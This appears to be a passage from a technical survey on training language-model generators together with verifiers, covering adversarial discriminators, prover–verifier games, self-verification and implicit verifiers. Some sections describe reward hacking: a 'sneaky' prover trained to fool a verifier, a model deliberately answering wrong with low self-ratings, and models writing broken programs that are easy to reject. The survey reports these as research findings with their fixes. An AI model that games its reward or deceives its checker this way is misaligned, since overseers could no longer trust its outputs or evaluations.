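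*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to long mathematical reasoning. Since a gradient can't pass through sampled words, the discriminator's scores reach the generator as rewards. In the main setup, the generator has 7 billion parameters and the discriminator 1.5 billion. The discriminator judges short passages more reliably than whole chains of reasoning, so the software cuts each chain into slices of up to about 320 tokens, trying to break where a new thought begins. The discriminator marks each slice as sound or unsound, and the generator's reward is the share of slices that pass, plus 1 if the final answer is right. A chain that ends in the wrong answer, 398, with two of three slices approved would get 0.67, and one that ends in the right answer, 408, with every slice approved would get 2.

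The discriminator's own reward has two parts. The adversarial objective rewards it for telling the generator's slices from slices of reference solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The alignment objective, with half the weight, rewards it for slice scores that agree with the correctness of the final answer. Both labels are crude. The adversarial objective counts a sound slice as fake if the generator wrote it, and the alignment objective counts 17 × 20 = 340 as unsound if a later slip leads to 398. Before joint training, the discriminator learned from slices that a commercial OpenAI model had labelled, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no". This balance guards against the one-sided labels that caused the collapse in *RL Tango*.

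On AIME 2024, averaged over 30 runs, the generator improved from 54.0% to 61.3%. The intermediate versions are more informative than the total:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| + fixed discriminator, prepared for slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| + trained discriminator, alignment part only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| + trained discriminator, adversarial part only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
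| + trained discriminator, both parts | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Unlike the toy task in *RL Tango*, this comparison includes a useful fixed discriminator. On AIME 2024, it accounts for 2.3 of the 5.0 points gained over answer-key training, and training the discriminator further accounts for the other 2.7. The static verifier in Cooper did far worse, but it supplied the whole reward. The answer key still supplied part of the reward here, which may have left less room for reward hacking.

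A discriminator may also learn to reward style over sound reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this happens when all expert text is treated as good and all model text as bad. It therefore adds the model's own solutions to the good examples when their answers agree with the expert's, and adds expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad ones. Liu and colleagues showed how readily a generator can learn style from a discriminator. They trained the discriminator to recognise the reasoning of Google's Gemini, and then trained the generator against it. Human experts could tell the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% of the time afterwards. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a discriminator to teach style on purpose, rewarding closeness to human demonstrations,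 and uses a separate check to reward correctness.

With short answers the problem largely disappears, because there is little style to copy. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) gives the discriminator only the question and the final answer, and uses its score as the sole reward. In the running example, the reference is always 408 and the generator writes 408 in 40% of its attempts. The formula for D* gives 408 a score of 1/(1 + 0.4), or 0.71, and 398 a score of 0. The best discriminator therefore ranks the right answer first, even though its training labels record only whether an answer came from the reference or the generator. GRPO turns these scores into +1.22 and −0.82, the same advantages that an answer key would produce.

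Real discriminators fall short of D*, and their size matters. On the multiplication of four-digit numbers, discriminators with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were enough to match training on exact rewards. On a harder task, writing code for an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, training with a 32-billion-parameter discriminator overtook training on exact rewards after 4,000 steps. Bou and colleagues' method matched or beat the baselines on final accuracy but not on speed, since they trained it for more steps. Its more important use is on tasks that have no checker. They trained a generator to write abstracts for US medical research grants, and human scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts written by leading commercial models.

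### Prover–verifier games

Unlike a discriminator, which compares the generator's output with examples, the verifier in a prover–verifier game has to find the right answer while a more capable model, the prover, argues for an answer that may be false. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier is trained to answer correctly, and the prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. So the two cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

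One task is to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that location. If there is no plus sign, the prover can only send the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it. A protocol is complete if some prover can always get a true "yes" accepted, and sound if no prover can get a false "yes" accepted. Verifiers trained alongside a purely helpful prover were easy to deceive because they had never needed to check what it sent.

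The equilibria depend on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier would use any information against it. If the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the particular question, it can give the right answer whatever the prover sends and never learn to check. If both choose at once, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. Every equilibrium yields a complete and sound protocol only when the verifier commits first, before seeing the question and expecting the prover's best response. This is the theoretical case for training the verifier first in each round.

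Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models and school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). One model plays two provers, depending on its instructions. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier is a separate, much smaller model that learns from an answer key to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Both models return to their initial weights at the start of every round. Only the verifier's training data carries over, as a growing mix of solutions from earlier provers, so each new verifier trains on the kinds of solutions that fooled earlier ones.

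The main finding is that how a prover was trained changed how well people could judge its solutions. Training a prover only for correct answers made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and human contractors with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging them. Over successive rounds of the game, the helpful prover's solutions instead became more accurate and easier for the contractors to judge. By the end, they were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for the contractors to catch, but this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

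The sneaky role seems to matter. When the prover had no assigned role and only maximised the verifier's score, repeated rounds still made most verifiers harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly. This is also a pilot result.

The size gap between the two models also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped growing more robust from round to round, perhaps because an equally capable prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Poorly chosen settings could also explain both failures.

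Training the prover for legibility lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the prover from the game reached about 60%, against about 80% for one trained only to be correct. They split the prover into a solver, which trains for correctness and then stays fixed, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solutions into a form the verifier can check while keeping the same answers. On school mathematics, the solver scored 57.0%, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a prover from the ordinary game 22.3%. This removes the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on human readers, and the game was meant to make solutions legible to people. They also note that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

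An untrained verifier can resist a prover that is only instructed to deceive. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet knew that its opponent was smaller. Those rates are weak evidence of how well a verifier would resist a prover trained against it. In the experiments of Kirchner and colleagues, dedicated attackers could still defeat verifiers that had a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fourth round of training, though the attackers needed more and more steps.

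### Gains and difficulties of separate weights

When one model plays both roles, an update to the generator can also make the verifier more lenient. Separate weights prevent this, but the generator can still find texts that the verifier already misjudges, as happened in Cooper when the verifier was kept fixed.

The generator also influences the verifier indirectly, because its answers become the verifier's training data. The strength of this influence depends on how those answers are labeled. In *RL Tango*, the generator affects which mistakes the verifier is trained on, but the answer key still determines whether each solution counts as right. A discriminator has no such fixed standard, because it learns to tell the references apart from whatever the generator currently writes.

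Separate models can also differ in size. Prover–verifier games depend on a small verifier, while Bou and colleagues got better results from a large one. They contrast their method with *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains one model as both generator and critic on expert answers and is still less accurate than training on exact rewards. But the two methods also compute rewards differently, so separate weights may not explain the gap. A disadvantage of using two models is that training has to hold both in memory and update both.

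The main difficulty is that one model may fall behind the other. If the verifier falls behind, its errors misdirect the generator's training. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier lowered results on all five benchmarks, and the verifier's error rate rose as the generator changed. Retraining the verifier can also go wrong when the new labels are poor.

In an adversarial design, the verifier can also become too accurate for the generator to learn from. If it recognises every generated answer, all the scores are close to zero, and GRPO amplifies the tiny differences that remain, which may be mostly noise. Bou and colleagues therefore skip the verifier's update whenever its recent accuracy passes a threshold, but force one after a certain number of skips so that it keeps up with changes in the generator. *RL Tango* doesn't need this safeguard, because its verifier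 gives the generator better guidance the more often it matches the answer key.

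## One model trained in both roles on outside labels

A single model can learn both to write answers and to judge them if some of its training prompts show it an answer and ask for a verdict. The labels for those prompts come from an answer key, unit tests or rankings of answers. Training then needs only one set of trainable weights, and the judging examples take little extra work to collect because reinforcement learning already produces thousands of answers marked right or wrong. But every update for one role also changes how the model performs the other.

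According to *FABSVer* (2026), models trained on answer-key rewards often accept their own wrong answers as correct, and the usual remedy is to train solving and self-verification together. In most of these designs, the generator's reward comes only from the answer key or the tests. Others also use the model's verdicts as the reward on prompts that have no answer key.

### Yes or no as a second task

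Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, call their method RL^V. In each training step the model solves problems, and an answer key marks the solutions. The marks are the rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning update. They also become labels for a judging prompt, which contains the problem, the solution and the question "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The objective adds the two tasks:

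J(θ) = J_RL(θ) + λ J_Verify(θ)

J_RL is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, and J_Verify is the average log-probability that the model gives to the right word. In this formula λ is the weight of the judging task, not the verifier's share of the generator's reward, and that share is zero. The model learns to judge by imitating the labels, and it gives its verdict in a single token without writing any reasoning. To avoid the kind of label imbalance that led to the collapse in *RL Tango*, the software repeats examples with the rarer label until the two labels balance.

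After training, a solution's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". With models that write short solutions, the best use of the scores was weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. In the earlier example of five answers to 17 × 24, two were 408 and three were 398, so a plain majority vote returns 398. If the verifier scores each 408 at 0.9 and each 398 at 0.3, the totals are 1.8 and 0.9, and the weighted vote returns 408.

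Sareen and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters this way. With 512 solutions per problem, it scored about 4 points higher on MATH-500 than a model trained only to solve, and it used samples up to 32 times more efficiently. On graduate-level physics questions, which it had not been trained on, the gain exceeded 10 points. However, the comparison model was a weak verifier. It also voted with its own "Yes" probabilities, but it had not been trained to judge and could not reason before giving a verdict.

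A more informative test paired the trained verifier with the original, untrained generator. Weighted voting beat majority voting by 5 points. With many samples, the pair came close to the fully trained model, even though the untrained generator solved only 34.1% of problems on the first attempt and the trained model solved 58.6%. Some of what the verifier learned therefore carried over to solutions unlike its training data.

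Sharing the weights reduced the verifier's accuracy only slightly. A separate verifier trained on the logged solutions from the same run was about as accurate, so the main benefit of sharing is not having to store and run a second model. Using an added output layer for the score instead made the model less accurate in both roles, whether that layer learned by classification or regression. PPO's value function, which predicts the expected reward, also worked as a verifier, but less well than RL^V.

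With GRPO, raising the weight λ lifted the verifier's accuracy from about 50% (chance on a balanced test) to about 80%, but lowered the model's solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, the verifier improved just as much, while solving accuracy was highest near λ = 1 and declined only slightly beyond it. The cause of this difference is unclear. Leave-One-Out PPO subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in the running example the advantages are +0.75 and −0.5 instead of +1.22 and −0.82. Smaller advantages give the judging task more relative weight at the same λ, so solving accuracy should have fallen further than with GRPO.

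### Whether practice in judging improves solving

Under Leave-One-Out PPO, the RL^V model also solved more problems at the first attempt than the model trained only to solve. Since it was trained on both tasks, this doesn't show what learning to judge contributes on its own. *Learning to Self-Verify* isolates that effect by removing the solving reward. At each step the model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems, and a rule-based checker marks them. The software discards malformed answers and any problem for which none of the eight answers was right. It then picks 128 answers, half of them right, from a wide range of problems. The model judges these, and GRPO rewards it for agreeing with the checker.

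The table gives average problem-solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after 1,000 training steps. The last two columns show training with both rewards, combined either within each step or in alternating phases.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving only | Judging only | Both in each step | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.4 |
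| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 40.3 |

A model trained only to judge solved about as many problems as one trained to solve them, and its solutions were much shorter. At 7 billion parameters, they averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the model trained to solve problems.

One explanation is that judging and solving overlap. In the formal description of the method, the judging prompt contains the question and the answer but not the reasoning behind the answer. A model asked whether 17 × 24 is 408, without seeing any working, has little choice but to do the multiplication. The judging reward then trains the same calculation that solving needs, and both tasks give one bit of feedback.

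Training a model to judge also seems to make it better at noticing its own mistakes. In another test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered far more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve recovered only slightly more often.

A second experiment found a much smaller effect on solving. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models using a method called RISE. Each PPO batch combines solutions to 1,024 problems with judgments of 128 of the model's own solutions. A rule-based checker gives each solution 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. A judgment consists of a written critique and a score, and it earns the full reward if its score matches the checker's. The comparison runs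 used the same settings but left out the judging task.

| Model | Solving, without judging task | Solving, RISE | Judging, without judging task | Judging, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 |

Solving improved by at most about one point, while judging improved much more. But the judging figures depend on how many solutions are right. The smallest RISE model solved 24.4% of the problems, so a verifier that rejected everything could have been right up to 75.6% of the time, slightly more often than the trained verifier. The comparison model's 26.8% is close to what it would get by accepting everything. On MATH-500 alone, the RISE model solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly, more than it would have got by accepting or rejecting everything. The verifier learned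 to tell right from wrong there, but part of the average gain comes from switching from accepting too much to rejecting more.

The solving-only baseline in *Learning to Self-Verify* may have been weak, which would make it easier for judging-only training to match. After 1,000 steps of training to solve, the instruction-tuned 7B model scored 70.9% on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues measured the same model at 73.8% before RISE training. The sampling settings differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

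The source of the solutions matters more for judging than for solving. When Liu and colleagues replaced the model's current solutions with ones written by an already trained model, accuracy dropped sharply at judging but stayed about the same at solving.

### Pairs of programs and two ways to collapse

A score for a single answer has no fixed scale. In a competitive programming example from *V1*, a model rated 16 candidate programs one at a time and gave 12 of them 10 out of 10. The program it selected was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared the candidates in pairs, it preferred a correct, efficient program. On the CodeContests benchmark, choosing among 16 programs by pairwise comparison instead of single ratings raised the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% to 73.3% without extra training.

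*V1* then trains a model with 4 billion parameters to make such comparisons. It rates both programs in a pair from 1 to 10, and the software rescales each rating to a value v between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward for the judgment is

r = ½ Σ (1 − |v − y|), counting only programs for which |v − y| ≤ 0.2

If the correct program gets 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.1, the reward is 0.9. If both get 0.9, it is 0.45.

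The 0.2 limit discourages the verifier from scoring every program 0.5, because that score earns no reward. Without the limit, a score of 0.5 always earns a reward of 0.5. A confident score earns more when it is right but nothing when it is wrong, so an unsure verifier gains little by giving one. *V1* found that without the limit, the verifier settled on middle scores, which were useless for choosing between programs.

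The other collapse affects the generator. If a pair can contain two incorrect programs, the model may start writing empty or obviously broken ones, because these are easy to reject and bring the judging role a high reward. Unit tests alone determine the generator's reward, so the judging reward must affect the generator through the shared weights. To prevent this collapse, *V1* trains the judging role only on pairs with at least one correct program.

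The incentive to fail on purpose is more direct when a model writes its answer and its score in the same text. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and then rate its answer. At first they added the rewards for the answer and the rating, and the model learned to give obviously wrong answers with very low ratings. In a simplified example, the model gets 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for a rating that matches the truth. If it has a 20% chance of answering a hard question correctly and a 70% chance of rating itself correctly, its expected reward is 0.9, which is less than the 1 point it can always get by deliberately answering wrong and giving a low rating.

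To fix this, they compute separate advantages for the answer and the rating. The answer's advantage updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the rating's advantage updates only the rating tokens. They also replaced fixed right-or-wrong targets for the ratings with a comparison within each group, which rewards a rating for being higher than the ratings of worse answers and lower than those of better ones. With fixed targets, nearly all ratings had gone to 1 within 17 steps because most of the answers were right. The verifier in *RL Tango* had the opposite problem and rejected everything.

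In *V1*, training a model to judge programs also made it better at writing them. During training, the comparison model generated eight programs per problem, while the co-trained model generated four programs and four judgments. The co-trained model's first attempts were still correct more often, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Training on pairwise judgments also worked better than training on single ratings. When each model selected from 16 programs, the pairwise version reached 53.9% on the older LiveCodeBench set and the single-rating version 47.4%. Training the judging role on programs that the original model had written in advance gave worse results on all three benchmarks than training it on the current model's programs.

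### Tests in place of verdicts

A verifier for code can also write unit tests and judge programs by whether they pass. The same test can check every candidate program, and writing it may take much less skill than solving the problem, because the expected output for one small input is often easy to work out by hand.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method for training one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on the new tests and on the tests that came with the dataset. A program's reward is the number of dataset tests it passes, so the model's own tests don't affect it. CURE then updates the same weights twice, once for programs and once for tests.

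CURE needs no reference programs, which are expensive to collect, but it does need the dataset's tests. They determine which of the model's programs count as correct, and those programs in turn determine the reward for each generated test:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass it.

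Suppose two of five programs are correct. A test that both correct programs pass and two of the three incorrect ones fail gets a reward of 2. A test that rejects a correct program and lets one incorrect program through gets −1. A trivial test that every program passes gets 0.

The rule estimates a quantity from a theorem about choosing programs by the number of tests they pass:

μ = p_u (1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u) p_00

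Here p_u is the probability that a generated test is right, p_01 the probability that an incorrect program passes a right test, and p_00 the probability that it passes a wrong one. As the number of tests grows, the probability that a correct program passes more tests than an incorrect one approaches 1 if and only if μ is positive. A simpler reward, given for any test that all correct programs passed, left p_01 at 42.2% and p_00 at 14.7%. CURE's reward lowered them to 36.5% and 9.1%.

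Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 problems. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 points and the share of correct programs rose by 5.3. When the model used 16 of its own tests to choose among 16 programs, accuracy rose by 9.0 points, which suggests that the better tests contributed to this gain along with the better programs.

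They then trained a different, larger model, using tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model as the only source of reward. The larger model improved about as much as it did with the dataset's tests. In this experiment, generated tests did determine the generator's reward, but the tester was a separate model that was no longer being trained.

### Ranking its own open-ended answers

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on three kinds of prompts. Mathematics and coding problems are graded by an ordinary checker. Ranking prompts train the model to judge, using questions with several answers that people or other AI models have already ranked. Open-ended requests, such as for an essay or advice, come without tests, so the model writes eight answers, reads them all in one prompt and scores them, and the scores become the GRPO rewards. The model therefore supplies its own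 reward only for open-ended requests, and the rewards for the other two kinds of prompts rely on the checker or the existing rankings.

The reward for a ranking prompt is Kendall's τ, which measures how well two orderings agree:

τ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ sign[(s_i − s_j)(g_i − g_j)]

The sum runs over all pairs of the N answers. The s values are the model's scores and the g values are the reference scores, which are higher for better answers. A pair adds +1 if the two orderings agree, −1 if they disagree and 0 if the model scores both answers the same. Suppose the reference order is A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the model scores them 8, 9, 5 and 5. The model has A and B the wrong way round (−1) and ties C with D (0), but it gets the other four pairs right (+4). The sum is 3 and there are six pairs, so τ is 3/6 = 0.5.

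The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended requests so that the model learns some ranking skill before its scores are used as rewards. Scoring all eight answers together also removes one incentive for the leniency that *Soft-SVeRL* warns of in shared verifiers, because adding a point to every score leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged.

Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO training guided by a separate, fixed reward model that also writes out scores. Both started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. AlpacaEval measures the quality of open-ended answers, with GPT-4o as the judge, and RewardBench measures how well a model picks the better of two answers. The ratios give the mix of ranking, reasoning and open-ended prompts. A dash marks an unreported figure.

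| Training | AlpacaEval | Mathematics average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| Separate reward model | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |
| URPO, 1:1:1 | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |
| URPO, 1:1:0 | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| URPO, 1:0:1 | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| URPO, 0:1:1 | – | – | 62.39 |

The two main results, 44.84 against 42.24 on AlpacaEval and 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, come from different models. The model that scored 85.15 was trained without open-ended requests, so its own scores never served as a reward. The model trained on the 1:0:1 mix did use its own scores as rewards and reached 84.70 on RewardBench, which is better evidence that a model can learn from its own scores and still judge well.

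Without ranking prompts, the model's RewardBench score fell to 62.39, not far above the untrained model's score. This test of a single model is the evidence for the survey claim mentioned earlier that outside preference data is a strict prerequisite.

The gain on AlpacaEval is less certain. It was largest with equal parts of all three kinds of prompts. Three other mixes scored between 42.1 and 42.9, about the same as the separate reward model. The comparison also changes several things at once, because URPO's verifier shares the generator's weights and keeps learning, and the generator also trains on the ranking data. A run scored by a frozen copy of the URPO model would help separate these effects.

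URPO again beat the baseline on AlpacaEval when applied to other models, by 2.5 points with Qwen3-8B and 5.3 points with a version of Llama 3.1 given extra training on reasoning data. Its mathematics average was slightly lower than the baseline's on Qwen3 and a point higher on that version of Llama. Training collapsed on the ordinary Llama 3.1 model, which apparently lacked the basic skills needed at the start.

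### Transfer and interference

Training on one task can improve the other, but not equally in both directions. *Learning to Self-Verify* also had its models judge solutions written by another model. Training only to judge raised their accuracy at this by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training only to solve changed it by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points. Only the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained almost as much from solving as from judging, so the asymmetry may shrink with size. In CURE, by contrast, training a 14-billion-parameter model only to write programs did not improve the tests it wrote.

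Better judgment also doesn't always make a model a better writer. The URPO model trained without open-ended requests had a higher RewardBench score than the separate reward model, but it scored 10 points below the untrained model on AlpacaEval. Picking the better of two essays may exercise little of the skill needed to write one, whereas checking a calculation exercises the skill needed to do it.

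Transfer also depends on how training combines the updates. Qiu and colleagues kept the updates for answers and ratings on separate tokens, and the quality of single answers barely changed. Accuracy on the visual mathematics benchmark MathVista was 62.4%, against 62.2% for plain GRPO, and scores on two other tasks were slightly lower. The benefit came from using the ratings to select answers. The best-rated of eight answers was right 65.0% of the time, against 62.9% for a majority vote among the GRPO model's answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify*, the 7B model did worse than with solving-only training when every step mixed both rewards, but better when training alternated between them.

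Some of this interference may come from the direction of the updates. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) measured update directions for a different pair of skills, reasoning and tool use. The parameter updates for the two skills were nearly at right angles, while updates for the same skill pointed in similar directions. Updates at right angles don't undo each other. But if both are equally large, a step of fixed length in their combined direction gives each skill only about 71% of the progress it would get from a step of the same length devoted to it alone.

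If GRPO computes one average reward for both roles, the update can discourage the model's answers on average because judging is the easier task. For example, if the five answers to 17 × 24 get rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and five judgments get 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, the mean of all ten is 0.6. A right answer then gets an advantage of +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. With a separate average for the answers, these would be +1.22 and −0.82.

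*IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested separate rewards for each role in a search agent where one model both plans searches and summarises what it finds. Neither role is a verifier, but the two share weights, as a generator and verifier do when one model plays both roles. Rewarding only the final answer gave an average score of 48.9 on five benchmarks. Adding separate rewards for each role lowered the average to 47.2 when they were normalised together, but raised it to 50.7 when they were normalised within each role.

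Another way to prevent interference is to share only part of the weights. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) builds a verifier on a frozen generator by adding trainable weights, about 1% of the generator's size, that are used only for judging. Because the generator is frozen, learning to judge can't improve its answers either.

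## Implicit verifiers: reading the reward from token probabilities

An implicit verifier is an ordinary language model whose score for an answer is the log-ratio reward defined earlier, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The KL penalty that most reinforcement learning recipes use justifies treating this ratio as a measure of quality.

### From the KL penalty to the log-ratio

For each question x, a generator trained with a KL penalty maximises

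E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and the average is over the generator's own answers. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns this into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. Training can't change the term β log Z(x), and the remaining divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. The best generator is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

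r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

So anyone with the reference model and the perfectly trained generator can work out the reward, except for a term that depends only on the question.

Suppose 17 × 24 has only two possible answers, 408 with a reward of 1 and 398 with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 40% and 60%. With β = 0.5, the probability of 408 is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, which makes Z about 3.56. The best generator then gives 408 a probability of 83% and 398 a probability of 17%. The log-ratio rewards are +0.37 for 408 and −0.63 for 398. The question's term, β log Z, is 0.63, and adding it to both restores the original rewards of 1 and 0.

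For a real question, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which is too many to add up. But comparing two answers to the same question doesn't require Z. The difference between +0.37 and −0.63 is 1, the same as the difference between the original rewards. GRPO also works without Z, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes anything that all the answers share.

### Training on comparisons without a separate verifier

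Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this result to derive the loss for DPO. Reward models trained on human choices usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). DPO keeps that assumption but replaces each r with the log-ratio formula. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the Z terms cancel, leaving the loss

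loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

This loss can be computed from two language models and a set of labelled pairs. At the start of training, the generator is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. For the optimal generator in the arithmetic example, the difference is 1 and the loss is 0.31.

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current ranking is. A pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the log-ratios rank it incorrectly by 2, and 0.12 if they rank it correctly by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

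They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio can represent any reward function in the Bradley–Terry framework, up to a term that depends only on the question. Using the ratio therefore doesn't limit which preferences a model can express. But it may affect which preferences the model learns from a finite set of examples, which is the main objection to implicit verifiers.

Basic DPO is not co-training, because the comparisons usually come from a fixed dataset and the log-ratio never scores a new answer. The log-ratio becomes a verifier when a training method uses it to score answers the generator has just written.

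### Token rewards from outcome labels

The log-ratio has another useful property. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token:

r(y) = Σ_t r(y_t), with r(y_t) = β log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed using these terms as a process reward. The verifier is trained only on whether whole answers are right, with DPO's loss or the cross-entropy loss given earlier, and the same model provides the token scores with no extra labelling.

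For example, a wrong answer to 17 × 24 might consist of the four tokens "340", "+58", "=" and "398". The probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used.

| Token | Reference model | Verifier | Ratio | Token reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| +58 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.069 | −0.065 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.065 |
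| 398 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.10 | +0.005 | −0.060 |

The token with the mistake gets the low score, since 17 × 4 is 68. The final number gets a slightly positive score because 398 is the correct sum of 340 and 58. No label marked "+58" as wrong, but it appears mostly in wrong answers, while "340" appears in both right and wrong ones. Training has to change the probabilities of the tokens that distinguish right answers from wrong ones in order to give right answers high totals and wrong answers low ones.

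Yuan and colleagues also showed what the running total means. At any point in an answer, it equals

β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average is over all the ways the reference model could finish the answer from there. The proof is short. For a complete answer, exp(r/β) is π/π_ref. Averaging this over the reference model's continuations cancels π_ref and leaves the verifier's own probabilities for those continuations, which add up to 1. Only the ratio for the text written so far remains.

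The running total therefore lies between the average score of the possible continuations and the highest. Step labels usually come from sampled continuations and estimate one of these two bounds. Counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeds tends to overrate it, while using the share that succeed can underrate it when the model is too weak to finish. A value between the bounds may reduce both errors. However, the formula holds for any pair of language models, even untrained ones, and r is the verifier's own score, not the true correctness of the answer. The formula therefore ensures that the token scores are consistent with the total, but their accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

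Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using four different losses. Each resulting verifier chose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions that three other models had written for MATH-500, scoring each solution by its worst step. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions, along with each verifier's accuracy when it solved the problems itself. NCA and KTO are alternatives to DPO's loss.

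| Training loss | Choosing solutions | Solving problems |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| None (raw probabilities) | 45.8 | 45.2 |

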